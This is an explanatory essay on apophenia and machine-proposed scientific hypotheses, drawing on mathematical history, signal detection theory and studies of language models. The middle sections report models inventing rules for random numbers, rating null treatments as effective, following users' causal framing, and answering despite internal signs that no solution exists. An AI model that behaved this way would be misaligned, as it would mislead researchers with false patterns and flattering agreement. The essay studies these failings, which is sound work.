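# How to tell a fruitful machine-proposed hypothesis from a false pattern

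## What is apophenia, and how does it differ from a good guess?

Apophenia is the perception of a meaningful pattern or connection where there is none. The psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word in 1958 while describing schizophrenia, and psychologists now apply it to a tendency that most people have to some degree. It matters in science because a scientific guess also begins with someone seeing a connection that others have missed. The problem has grown now that AI systems propose hypotheses faster than anyone can test them. A machine-proposed hypothesis is a testable claim or mathematical conjecture whose main idea came from an AI system. Some are fruitful, meaning that work on them yields new knowledge even if the hypothesis turns out to be false. Others are false patterns, and whoever decides what to test has to tell the two apart with little more than the proposal to go on.

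### Two numerical coincidences

In 1978 the mathematician John McKay noticed that

$$196{,}884 = 196{,}883 + 1.$$

The left side comes from the j-function, which mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century. Its series expansion has whole-number coefficients, including the consecutive terms 196,884, 21,493,760 and 864,299,970. The number 196,883 comes from a different subject, the theory of symmetry. The Monster is the largest of the 26 "sporadic" finite simple groups, which are basic building blocks of symmetry that fit into no infinite family, and it has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Mathematicians study a group by representing its elements as matrices, and the smallest matrices that represent the Monster non-trivially have 196,883 rows. At the time, nobody had proved that the Monster existed.

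John Conway, who had shown McKay the number, replied that the idea was ridiculous: "it's moonshine!" The exchange appears in the obituary *John Keith Stuart McKay* (2023). Most mathematicians dismissed the match as a fluke, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians Chase Moonshine's Shadow*. Then John Thompson looked at the coefficients that come next. Tatitscheff (2019), in *A short introduction to Monstrous Moonshine*, lists the sums he found, which begin

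$$21{,}493{,}760 = 1 + 196{,}883 + 21{,}296{,}876,$$

$$864{,}299{,}970 = 2\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 196{,}883 + 21{,}296{,}876 + 842{,}609{,}326.$$

Every number on the right, apart from the multiplier 2, is the size of one of the Monster's irreducible representations, which do not break up into smaller ones. Since 1 is among those sizes, anyone can write any whole number as such a sum by adding enough 1s. Thompson's equations are persuasive because they need so few terms.

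Thompson conjectured that the Monster acts on an infinite-dimensional space made of finite layers, and that the j-function's coefficients are the dimensions of those layers. Conway and Simon Norton extended the conjecture to a separate function for each element of the group. Igor Frenkel, James Lepowsky and Arne Meurman built the space, and Richard Borcherds, who won a Fields Medal, proved that its functions are the ones Conway and Norton had listed. *Borcherds' proof of the Conway-Norton conjecture* (Jurisich, 2009) summarises the argument. In *Monstrous Moonshine*, Gannon describes the results as including a new deep link between number theory and algebra and closer work between pure mathematicians and mathematical physicists.

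Arthur Eddington's number had a more respectable start. Eddington was the astronomer who had helped to confirm Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight, and in 1929 he turned to the fine-structure constant, a pure number that governs the splitting of spectral lines. Its inverse is close to 137. Eddington derived the inverse from theory:

$$16 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 16\times(16-1) = 136.$$

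A symmetric 16 × 16 matrix has 136 independent entries, and in Eddington's scheme such a matrix described a pair of particles, as *How vacuum fluctuations determine the properties of the vacuum* (2018) explains. Measurements disagreed with this number, but Eddington wrote, "I cannot persuade myself that the fault lies with the theory" (quoted in Kragh's *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything*, 2015). When experiments kept pointing to 137, he added one unit and declared the value to be exactly 137. Accounts differ on where the extra unit came from. Kragh traces it to Eddington's reading of the exclusion principle, under which any two elementary particles are indistinguishable, while *How vacuum fluctuations determine the properties of the vacuum* traces it to the electron's orbital motion about the proton. The modern measured value is about 137.036, which is not a whole number.

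Eddington went on to calculate most of the constants of physics, and his results agreed impressively with the measured values. His first derivation of the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's gave 1847.6, while the list that Kragh reprints has 1836.34, next to a measured 1836.27. The same list gives 572 for the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands, against an observed 560. Astronomers now put that constant near 70, so Eddington's derivation from first principles had reproduced a measurement that was too high by a factor of about eight.

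Wolfgang Pauli called Eddington's ideas "complete nonsense" in a 1929 letter, and most physicists came to reject the theory. But Kragh credits Eddington with turning the fine-structure constant from a quantity that appeared in spectroscopy into a fundamental constant whose value physicists should want to explain.

When each was proposed, Eddington's idea had better credentials than McKay's. Eddington was famous and had derived his result from a leading equation of quantum physics, while McKay had a sum and no explanation for it. The two ideas fared differently against new numbers. Thompson tried coefficients that had played no part in McKay's remark, and they fitted. Eddington changed his derivation when a number did not fit.

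### Conrad's word

Conrad built his term from the Greek for "away" and "to show". Slate (2014) contrasts an apophany, a false insight into how things connect, with an epiphany, which is a true one. The Swiss psychologist Peter Brugger brought the term into English in 2001. Conrad defined it as both an "unmotivated seeing of connections" and a "specific experience of an abnormal meaningfulness". *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy* quotes this definition and gives the example of a newspaper left open at a story about email hacking. A person with mild schizotypal traits might wonder whether this is a sign, while a person in a psychosis may be certain that it is a warning.

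Pareidolia is the perceptual form of apophenia, such as seeing faces in clouds or hearing voices in the hum of a fan. Apophenia also covers connections that nobody could see or hear, such as one between two sets of numbers.

One can tell apophenia from a good guess by examining how the claim relates to the evidence its proposer had. The feeling of revelation does not help, because people who are right have it too. Implausibility does not settle the matter either, since McKay's equation was implausible but correct. Ritunnano and Bortolotti (2021), in *Do delusions have and give meaning?*, point out that a deluded person's belief that everyone is judging them could well be true; it is a delusion because the person lacks sufficient evidence for it.

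### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory is a way to measure how well someone separates patterns from noise. A judge looks at many cases, some with a real signal and some with only noise, and says "signal" or "no signal" to each. Answering "signal" is a hit if there is one and a false alarm if there is only noise. A judge can also miss a signal or correctly reject noise.

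Suppose each case gives the judge some amount of evidence. For noise, the amounts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For signals, they follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 1. The curves overlap heavily, so no rule avoids all errors. The judge says "signal" whenever the evidence exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, halfway between the means, the judge catches 69% of the signals and raises a false alarm on 31% of the noise. A bolder judge who lowers the threshold to 0 catches 84% of the signals but raises a false alarm on 50% of the noise.

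| Distance between noise and signal | Threshold | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | halfway | 69% | 31% |
| 1 standard deviation | at the noise mean | 84% | 50% |
| 2 standard deviations | halfway | 84% | 16% |

The last row belongs to a more skilled judge, whose evidence keeps signal and noise further apart. This judge finds as many signals as the bold one with a third of the false alarms. Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, give the standard formulas for the two quantities, where Z converts a proportion into standard deviations:

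$$d' = Z(\text{hit rate}) - Z(\text{false-alarm rate}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[Z(\text{hit rate}) + Z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right].$$

The first, d′, is the sensitivity, which is 1 in the first two rows of the table and 2 in the last. The second, c, is the threshold's position relative to the halfway point, and it falls from 0 to −0.5 when the judge becomes bolder. Becoming bolder doesn't change the sensitivity, which rises only with more skill or better evidence.

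When the threshold is lowered, the number of false alarms added for each extra good idea depends on the base rate, the share of all proposals that are fruitful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are fruitful. The halfway threshold passes 69 good ideas and 278 bad ones, while the lower threshold passes 84 good ideas and 450 bad ones. Accepting 172 more false alarms to find 15 more good ideas may be worthwhile if each check takes a minute, but not if it takes a year in a laboratory.

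### People who see more patterns

Müller and Hartmann used this method on 723 people, who looked at grey, noisy images and decided whether each contained a face (or, for half of them, a house). Belief in the paranormal was associated with more false alarms, a looser threshold and slightly lower sensitivity. It was not associated with fewer misses, as it would have been if believers were simply more willing to report a signal. Believers were also more confident than others when they raised a false alarm, but not when a signal was present. These effects were small. One standard deviation of extra belief was associated with about 10% higher odds of a false alarm and a d′ 0.03 lower, compared with an average of 1.57. The share of images with a real signal had a much larger effect, with the false-alarm rate rising from 15% to 26% as that share went from a quarter to three quarters.

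Believing a theory can itself lead people to see patterns. In *Connecting the dots*, van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017) found that people who saw patterns in random coin tosses were more inclined to conspiracy theories and supernatural beliefs. They also found that manipulating people's belief in one conspiracy theory changed how much those people saw patterns in world events.

Psychologists most often connect apophenia with the personality trait of openness to experience, roughly an appetite for novelty, imagination and art. In *Apophenia as the disposition to false positives* (2020), with samples of 1,193 and 195 people, openness was associated with more false alarms on a range of computer tasks, as was psychoticism, the mild form of psychotic symptoms. Neither trait was associated with misses, and differences in intelligence did not explain the result. The evidence on psychotic-like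 traits is mixed. *No Correlation Between Perception of Meaning and Positive Schizotypy* reports three experiments in Japan that found no relation between such traits and either sensitivity or threshold.

The same disposition may also help people find real patterns. *The neuromodulator of exploration*, a theory of dopamine's role in personality, links both openness and apophenia to a readiness to detect which things vary together, and proposes that this readiness can go too far, so that people read meaning into coincidence. Open people are also less likely to ignore things they have learned are irrelevant. *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits*, a review, describes this as an advantage in tasks that require working out a hidden rule.

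Apophenia is only partly linked to creativity. Rominger, Fink and Perchtold-Stefan (2024), in *Experiencing more meaningful coincidences is associated with more real-life creativity?*, ran three studies, two of them with daily diaries. People who noticed more meaningful coincidences reported more creative activities, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.35. They did not do consistently better on tests of creative potential, such as completing a drawing or naming unrelated words, and the link with openness was also inconsistent. The correlation came from activities such as literature, sport and the arts, but not from science and engineering in any of the three studies. These results therefore give little reason to think that people who notice more coincidences make better guesses about nature. In a study that PsyPost (2018) covered, people high in apophenia had trouble telling profound statements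 from ones that only sound profound, which suggests poorer judgement.

### Machines that propose, and how proposals fail

Several kinds of system now propose hypotheses, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces their history. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can draft hypotheses directly, and some systems use several models to generate, debate and rank ideas. Literature-graph systems look for missing links between published findings. They build on Don Swanson's 1986 work, which joined papers on fish oil and blood viscosity to papers on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, when no publication had connected fish oil to the syndrome. Formula searchers look for equations that fit numerical data. BACON, an early one, looked for constant ratios and products of measured quantities.

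Each method can produce false patterns in its own way. A formula searcher with enough operations to combine will fit almost any number, as Eddington did by hand. In a large literature, two unrelated topics will often share some intermediate term. Whether language models report patterns in noise is a question for experiment. With any of these methods, a user can easily lower the threshold by asking for a thousand proposals instead of ten, but this doesn't improve sensitivity.

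A proposal can fail by being false, like Eddington's 137. It can also be correct but already known, like the forms of familiar scientific laws that BACON rediscovered. This work taught its builders something about discovery but added nothing to physics. Or a proposal can be new and true but useless, because nothing follows from it and nobody needs it. *Monstrous moonshine and the classification of CFT* gives an example from Lie algebras, a type of algebraic structure. Mathematicians could keep classifying them dimension by dimension, but such work often ends in a "stale and useless list". An experiment or a proof exposes only the false proposals. A literature search can catch the known ones, but neither check catches the useless ones.

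Pursuing a hypothesis means spending time and resources on it without yet accepting it as established. This can be reasonable even if the hypothesis is probably false, as long as the expected benefit outweighs the time and resources it is expected to take. In 1978 nobody had grounds to accept that the Monster had anything to do with the j-function. But Fischer, Livingstone and Thorne had computed the sizes of the Monster's irreducible representations that year, so checking McKay's idea against the next coefficient took one line of addition.

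## Do language models see patterns that are not there?

Language models often report patterns in noise, especially when the question assumes there is one. In the plainest test, from *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025), Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues gave five models 724 series of integers and asked them to explain the regularity in each. The title comes from Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that people suppose more order in the world than they find there.

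### Random numbers

Each prompt showed five terms of a series and asked for a one-sentence explanation. Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding 8 each time. Others followed a rule except for one term that was off by one, and 100 series consisted of random integers between 1 and 99. Three of the models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 were not. An explanation counted as a success if it did not contradict the five numbers. For series without a clean rule, the answer "random" also counted.

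All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly. On the random series their success rate averaged 26.8%, and the best model, o3, reached 52%. In a preliminary trial with the series 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, GPT-4.1 answered that the steps alternate between adding 31 and subtracting 24. That rule fits the first three numbers but would make the fourth 40, not 25. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini also tried atomic numbers, football players, tarot, the Bible and telephone country codes, none of which fitted.

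Ishikawa and colleagues then repeated the test with an extra sentence in the prompt telling the models they could call a series random if they found no significant regularity. The table gives the results for the 100 random series.

| Model | Answered "random", first prompt | Answered "random", with permission | Success, first prompt | Success, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 83% | 8% | 83% |
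| o3 | 28% | 87% | 52% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 93% | 43% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% | 0% | 86% |
| Average | 12.8% | 75.8% | 26.8% | 78.0% |

In signal detection terms, the extra sentence raised the models' threshold for reporting a pattern. The average false-alarm rate, counting any rule offered for a random series as a false alarm, fell from about 87% to 24%, and the models did no worse on series with clean rules. But they began to miss fainter patterns. For example, the series 4, 13, 22, 32, 40 rises by 9 each time, except that the fourth term is one too high. When allowed to answer "random", o4-mini did so for 31% of series like this one, up from none without that permission. The scoring counted those answers as successes, but they are misses if the goal is to find real patterns.

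Someone who asks a model for a hypothesis to explain some data is using the first kind of prompt. Telling the model it may find nothing takes only one more sentence, though it made almost no difference to Gemini's success rate.

### How far to trust the test

The first prompt is a leading question, which can sway people too. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) cites experiments in which observers who expected to see faces or letters reported them in about a third of images that contained only noise. Ishikawa and colleagues did not test people, so their results can't show whether models do this more than people would.

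The researchers used a language model, o3, as the grader, or model judge, so it marked its own answers along with the others. They had compared its verdicts with their own on only 21 explanations. It disagreed with them once about whether an explanation was acceptable, when it rejected a Fibonacci-based rule that did fit. Errors at that rate would not change the overall result, but 21 cases are too few to rule out a higher rate.

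As judge, o3 rejected 48 of the 100 explanations it had written for the random series. It had called 28 of those series random, so at most 72 explanations offered a rule, and it rejected at least two thirds of its own rules. The model had often offered a rule that it could recognise as bad when asked to check it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which reasoning models had internal signs that a problem had no solution but did not state this in their answers.

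Most of the models' rules failed because they contradicted numbers in the prompt. These failures can't be excused on the grounds that every series of five numbers has some rule, because the grading accepted any rule that agreed with the numbers shown. Some polynomial of degree four or less passes through any five points, and the grading would have accepted it. For 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, that polynomial gives −68 as the next term.

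The objection does expose a different weakness in the test, which gave credit for accidental fits. For the random series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 found two interleaved sequences, one falling by 27 and the other rising by 24. This rule fits all five numbers and was counted as a success, but it needs two starting values and two step sizes, so it uses four chosen numbers to account for five. Eddington's derivations had a similar freedom. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from visual puzzles. There, o3 produced a five-step procedure about colours and repeating rows that gave the right output for every demonstration but was unrelated to the intended idea. Such rules seem to appear when a model has run out of simpler ones. They are harder to catch than GPT-4.1's alternating sums because checking them against the data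 they came from reveals no error.

### Groups, companies and coincidences

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with about 100 people on each of three tasks from psychology, running each model 100 times per task.

In the first task, participants read 39 statements about animals in two fictional groups and choose a teammate from one of the groups. The larger group has 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 and 4, so the proportion of good acts is the same in both. The second task has the same design but uses news about two companies. In the third, participants read two stories and rate how strongly the events in each are connected, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), with 4 labelled "uncertain". In one story, emails between your boss and a coworker increase sharply the day before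 you learn you will not get a promotion. In the other, the owners of three construction companies stay at the same bed and breakfast, and all three companies later raise their prices.

| Task | Neutral answer | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller animal group | 50% | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the company with fewer reports | 50% | 40% | 31% | 43% |
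| Rating of the connection in the stories | 4 | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

Mai and colleagues interpret the first two rows as an illusion in which models associate good behaviour with whichever group they read more about. But preferring the better-documented group can be rational. Suppose that before reading anything, a judge considers every rate of good behaviour from 0 to 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After seeing $g$ good acts out of $n$, the judge should expect a rate of $(g+1)/(n+2)$. For the two groups this gives

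$$\frac{18+1}{26+2} = 0.679, \qquad \frac{9+1}{13+2} = 0.667.$$

The difference is tiny, but a judge who has to choose should pick the larger group every time. The comparison with people also exaggerates the gap, because many runs of one model can repeat the same slight preference, while a hundred people have different tastes. The instructions also told participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

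One control tests this objection. Mai and colleagues gave the larger group a worse record, with 16 good acts and 8 bad ones, and left the smaller group at 9 and 4. Under a uniform prior, the expected share of good acts is now higher for the smaller group, at 0.667 against 0.654. All four models in this control still chose the larger group most of the time, and GPT-5.2 picked the smaller one in only 31% of runs. A more sceptical prior could still justify their choice. A judge who starts out expecting half of all acts to be good, as firmly as if they had already seen six acts, gets 0.633 for the larger group and 0.632 for the smaller. This defence is narrow, and it does not sound like the models' explanations, which mostly cited the number of positive statements or a general impression.

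The models could use proportions when the number of statements was equal. Six of eight results fell between 40% and 60% when the records were also equal, and the models favoured the better record in seven of eight when the records differed. The amount of text misled them. If the same bias carries over to science, a model will tend to favour hypotheses about subjects with a large literature, whatever the quality of the evidence.

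The neutral answer in the stories is debatable as well. If three competitors stay under one roof and then all raise their prices, many people would reasonably suspect an agreement, and a rating of 5 may be better than a 4. The controls show that the ratings respond to evidence. The four models' averages were between 2.55 and 2.67 when the order of events counted against a connection, and between 6.61 and 6.98 when records confirmed one. The problem is in the ambiguous cases, where GPT-5.2 gave a suggestive coincidence 6.24, close to the 6.98 it gave a documented connection. Its average over ten stories was 6.17.

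Asking the models to think step by step narrowed the gap between them and people from 31 percentage points to 20 in the animal task, and from 9 to 6 in the company task. In the stories, their ratings fell from about 24% above people's to 11% above.

Mai and colleagues also tried to change the behaviour by altering the models' internal activity. They used sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into features that researchers can label, such as "negative behaviours" or "causal reasoning". They ran three open models with and without a reminder to compare proportions (or, for the stories, to consider alternative explanations) and noted which ten features changed most. Then they removed the reminder and shifted the model's activity in the same direction, a technique called steering. In the animal task, the models chose the smaller group 18 to 29 percentage points more often. In one, a small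 Llama model, the rate rose from 17% to 35%, and its average rating of the stories fell from 5.94 to 4.48.

Merely disturbing the Llama model did not have this effect. A random push of the same size left the rate at 15%, and a push in the opposite direction left it at 19%. But pushing ten randomly chosen features, each in line with how the reminder had changed it, raised the rate to 29%, two thirds of the way to the full effect. It also lowered the rating to 5.31. The reminder's effect therefore seems to involve many features, not just the ten that changed most.

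### Treatments that do nothing

Medical data offer a test closer to scientific work. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment. For instance, 20 of 50 treated patients and 20 of 50 untreated patients might recover. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the right answer was always 0. The average ratings were 75.7 for GPT-4o-Mini, 40.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini answered 0 about a fifth of the time, and GPT-4o-Mini never did.

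Ratings like these overstate the error somewhat. Models may avoid the ends of a scale, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge, and any doubt about a treatment tested on 20 patients can only raise the rating above 0. The experiment also included no effective treatments, so it didn't test whether the models would rate those higher. Still, a rating of 75 for a treatment with no visible benefit is hard to defend. All three models date from 2024.

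### A different failure from hallucination

A model hallucinates, in the usual sense, when it gets a fact wrong, such as by citing a paper that doesn't exist. With an illusory pattern, the facts can all be correct but the model connects them wrongly. Mai and colleagues draw the same distinction. GPT-4.1 had the five numbers in its prompt, and the models in the animal task had every statement about both groups. Checking a hypothesis's citations one by one catches hallucinations, but it won't catch a false pattern built from real findings.

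### Where the false patterns come from

Researchers have offered three main explanations, and the best supported is that the prompt calls for an answer. When Ishikawa and colleagues changed one sentence, most of the false alarms disappeared in four of the five models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a related weakness in tests of 20 models on questions with no good answer, such as those with a false premise. Additional training in reasoning made models 24% less likely, on average, to decline to answer, while a carefully written system prompt made them more likely to. But reasoning doesn't always make the problem worse, since the reasoning models in the number test reported randomness more often than the other two did. According to the title of *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), a single training example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains, which suggests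 that the threshold is easy to move. The prompt can't fully explain the problem, however, because the scales for the medical lists and the stories both offered a neutral answer, and the models seldom chose it.

The second explanation is that models learn from text in which people explain things. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that models reproduce the form of an explanation without checking it, and always supply one even where nothing justifies it. They call this "over-abduction", after abduction, the step from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Their argument is philosophical, but Akiba (2026), in *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs*, offers some experimental support. He gave a model the same numbers twice, once with meaningful names for the variables and once with codes. The model reliably chose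 the correct causal structure with the names but often chose wrongly with the codes, while still giving coherent-sounding explanations. Its correct answers had therefore depended partly on the names. Familiar words are not necessary for the illusion, though. Carro and colleagues used invented diseases and medicines in some of their lists, and the models rated those treatments as, if anything, slightly more effective.

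The third explanation is that models tend to agree with the user. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2024) asked models for headlines about 100 spurious correlations, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and American patents. GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro claimed or suggested causation in about a third of their headlines. All three models tested made more causal claims when the user wrongly described the relationship as causal. The increase was largest for GPT-4o-Mini, at 17%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate stayed low throughout. Models can also stick rigidly to a rule that the user supplies. *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies* (Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 were almost completely rigid, while Claude Opus 4.5 stayed flexible, and that extended reasoning helped little. A scientist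 who mentions a favourite theory in the prompt may therefore find that the model proposes the same theory. Agreement cannot explain the results with random numbers, because the user had proposed no particular rule there.

### Contrary results and newer models

On some tests, models are no more credulous than people. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) concerns cases where two causes share an effect. If the grass is wet and you learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely. Most models made this adjustment strongly, unlike people, who made it only weakly. Models were closer to the textbook rules, perhaps because they ignored causes the prompt did not mention.

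Models also raise fewer false alarms when a statistical test sets the threshold for them. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven models analysed experiments from which the researchers had removed any effect. They reported one in 5.4% to 7.9% of cases, close to the 5% that such a test allows, provided they fixed each analysis before seeing the data it would apply to. (The rate was 9.6% to 12.5% when they could try many analyses on the same data.)

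Image models sometimes miss patterns that people see and sometimes find patterns that people don't. *Diamonds in the Sky* (2026) reports that leading object detectors miss the animals people see in clouds. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* describes a family of image models that impose their own template on pure noise. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026), several models answered "human" for face-like objects in which people saw animals or cartoons.

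The models tested on number series all date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest model that Mai and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025. Their results don't clearly show that the problem fades as models improve. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, choices in the company task moved close to an even split, but ratings of the ambiguous stories rose from 4.44 to 6.24.

A false pattern does less harm if the model goes on to test it. Psychologists have studied how people test their guesses since 1960, using Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. Participants are told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and they test other triples before announcing what they think the rule is. The rule is that the numbers increase, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two", and to try only triples that agree with their guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which adapts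 the task to measure this habit in language models, reports that in Wason's original study 6 of 29 people announced the right rule at the first attempt and 21 did so eventually. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), twelve models played a version that uses word meanings instead of numbers. Reasoning models generally tested their guesses better than the others, but none came near the best possible performance.

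## Do the criteria that separate science from pseudoscience help?

The criteria philosophers use to separate science from pseudoscience help only a little with a hypothesis a machine has just proposed. Most depend on how people have treated a theory over many years, and a new proposal has no such history. Anyone can apply falsifiability at once, but too many false patterns also meet that criterion.

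Suppose an AI system searches the medical literature for new uses of old drugs. It proposes that a common allergy tablet slows vision loss in glaucoma, because papers on the tablet and papers on glaucoma mention the same protein. It predicts that in a year-long trial, patients who take the tablet will lose at least 20% less vision than patients who take a placebo. But the protein appears in papers on 300 drugs and 200 diseases, so the same reasoning would support any of 60,000 pairings. The proposal is precise and testable, but the choice of drug and disease is arbitrary.

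### Testable nonsense

Philosophers call the question of how to tell science from pseudoscience the demarcation problem, a name Karl Popper gave it. His answer grew out of a contrast he noticed in Vienna in 1919. The theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler could explain any human behaviour. Popper (1962), in *Science*, imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority, could say that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. But Einstein's theory of gravity could have failed, because it predicted that stars near the Sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and the photographs from Eddington's 1919 expedition might have shown no shift.

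Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it. The criterion applies to statements and systems of statements, so anyone can use it to assess a machine's proposal without knowing where the proposal came from.

The tablet proposal easily meets Popper's criterion, because it is false if patients on the tablet lose as much sight as the others. But the other 59,999 pairings would meet it too, as did Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Laudan (1983) points out in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* that flat-Earthers, Bigfoot searchers and builders of perpetual-motion machines all count as scientific under this criterion if they name an observation that would change their minds. Popper was not asking which theories are true or acceptable, and he thought that a pseudoscience might happen to find the truth. His criterion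 therefore doesn't help researchers choose which of the 60,000 pairings to test.

Ranking proposals by how boldly they predict would make it even harder to tell fruitful hypotheses from false patterns. Popper held that a theory is better the more it forbids, and that a confirmation counts only if people without the theory would have expected a different result. The tablet proposal does well on both counts, since it predicts a specific figure and no eye specialist expects the tablet to work. An arbitrary guess is often riskier than a well-grounded one because nobody has reason to expect it to come true.

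Falsifiability still helps identify vague hypotheses. If the system had proposed that the tablet "may influence pathways relevant to glaucoma", no trial could count against it, because the claim specifies neither the pathways nor the effect on the patient's sight. A claim that some dose of the tablet works is also hard to refute, since a failed trial rules out only the doses tested.

### A series of theories

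Imre Lakatos agreed that scientists should make risky predictions, but he denied that they should drop a theory as soon as one fails. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, discusses William Prout's theory that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen, so that atomic weights should be whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Jean Stas then measured chlorine's at 35.5. Prout's defenders could reply that chemists had failed to purify their chlorine. That sounds like an excuse, but it implies that better methods would separate chlorine into parts with whole-number weights. Natural chlorine did turn out to be a mixture, with about three atoms of weight 35 to every one of weight 37:

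$$\frac{3\times 35 + 37}{4} = 35.5.$$

Eddington also revised a whole-number theory after measurements went against it, but he only changed 136 to 137, a number experimenters already had.

Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, turns this kind of difference into a criterion. He considers a series of theories, each of which changes the previous one to deal with an awkward result. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A series that fails either test is degenerating, but its status can change because it may start to predict new facts again, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*. Lakatos calls it a "category mistake" to apply the word "scientific" to a single theory.

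The tablet proposal is the first in its series, so it has no revisions to judge. We can still apply half of the criterion before the trial, because it takes only logic to check whether a theory predicts more than its predecessors and rivals do. The tablet proposal passes, since no accepted account of glaucoma predicts that an allergy tablet will help, but almost all the other pairings would pass too. The other half requires the prediction to come true, which nobody will know until the trial is over.

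Lakatos also looked for a plan for further work. *Science and Pseudoscience* describes a research programme as a hard core of central claims, a protective belt of assumptions that scientists may change, and a "heuristic", or set of methods for solving problems. When a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian astronomer knows what to try next, such as working out where an unseen planet would have to be. The tablet proposal gives little such guidance. The system's output doesn't explain what the protein does in glaucoma, so if the trial fails, researchers will have no reason to try a higher dose rather than a different drug.

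This weakness is visible before the trial. But McKay's equation also came with no plan, and Lakatos warns that we should treat new programmes leniently because they may take decades to become empirically progressive.

### The conduct of a community

Thagard (1978), in *Why Astrology is a Pseudoscience*, judges whole disciplines by social and historical features as well as logical ones. On his account, a theory is pseudoscientific if it has long made less progress than its rivals and faces many unsolved problems, and if its supporters make little effort to solve those problems, do not compare the theory with the alternatives, and consider evidence selectively.

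According to an article from McGill University, astrologers did badly on a matching test, and their federation responded that "astrology may not always give quantifiable results but it works nonetheless". The article also says that Thagard did not object to astrology's origins, since chemistry grew out of alchemy, or to its lack of a mechanism, since continental drift was real before anyone could explain it.

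Thagard's conditions do not apply to the tablet proposal on the day the system produces it. The proposal has no supporters, no record of progress and no contrary results that anyone could ignore. *Paul Thagard's Demarcation Criteria* notes that the conditions work best for fields with many practitioners, and this proposal has none. The system may not even retain the proposal after the session ends.

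One could instead examine whether the people who run the system publish its failures, compare it with simpler methods and look for evidence against the proposals they like. Their conduct is some evidence of how far to trust their figures, including any estimate of the base rate. But it cannot help anyone choose between two proposals from the same run, because the same people with the same habits produced both. Someone with money for a single trial has to make that choice, and so needs to judge each claim rather than the practice that produced them all.

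### Laudan's objection and the replies

Laudan thought the search for a criterion had failed. He required a criterion to state conditions that all sciences meet and nothing else does, and to show that science is better supported by evidence than other beliefs. No candidate met both requirements. For instance, if science consists of well-tested claims, a physicist discussing an untested conjecture is not doing science, but a carpenter who knows that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint is.

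Laudan thought philosophers had merged the question of what makes a belief scientific with the question of what makes it well founded or "heuristically fertile", meaning useful for finding out more. He advised them to drop the first question and examine the "empirical and conceptual credentials" of each claim. This advice helps more with the tablet proposal than any of the criteria do. The proposal's only credential is the shared protein, which supports 60,000 pairings equally well and so gives no reason to test this one first. But Laudan offered no general way to weigh credentials, and he thought philosophers were still far from knowing when a claim is well confirmed.

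Work on demarcation declined after Laudan's paper, according to Sven Ove Hansson's *Science and Pseudo-Science* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It later revived with a volume of replies, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* calls a landmark. *Laudan vs. Lakatos* objects that Laudan did not discuss Lakatos's criterion, and argues that the criterion survives if the aim is to compare theories by how progressive they are.

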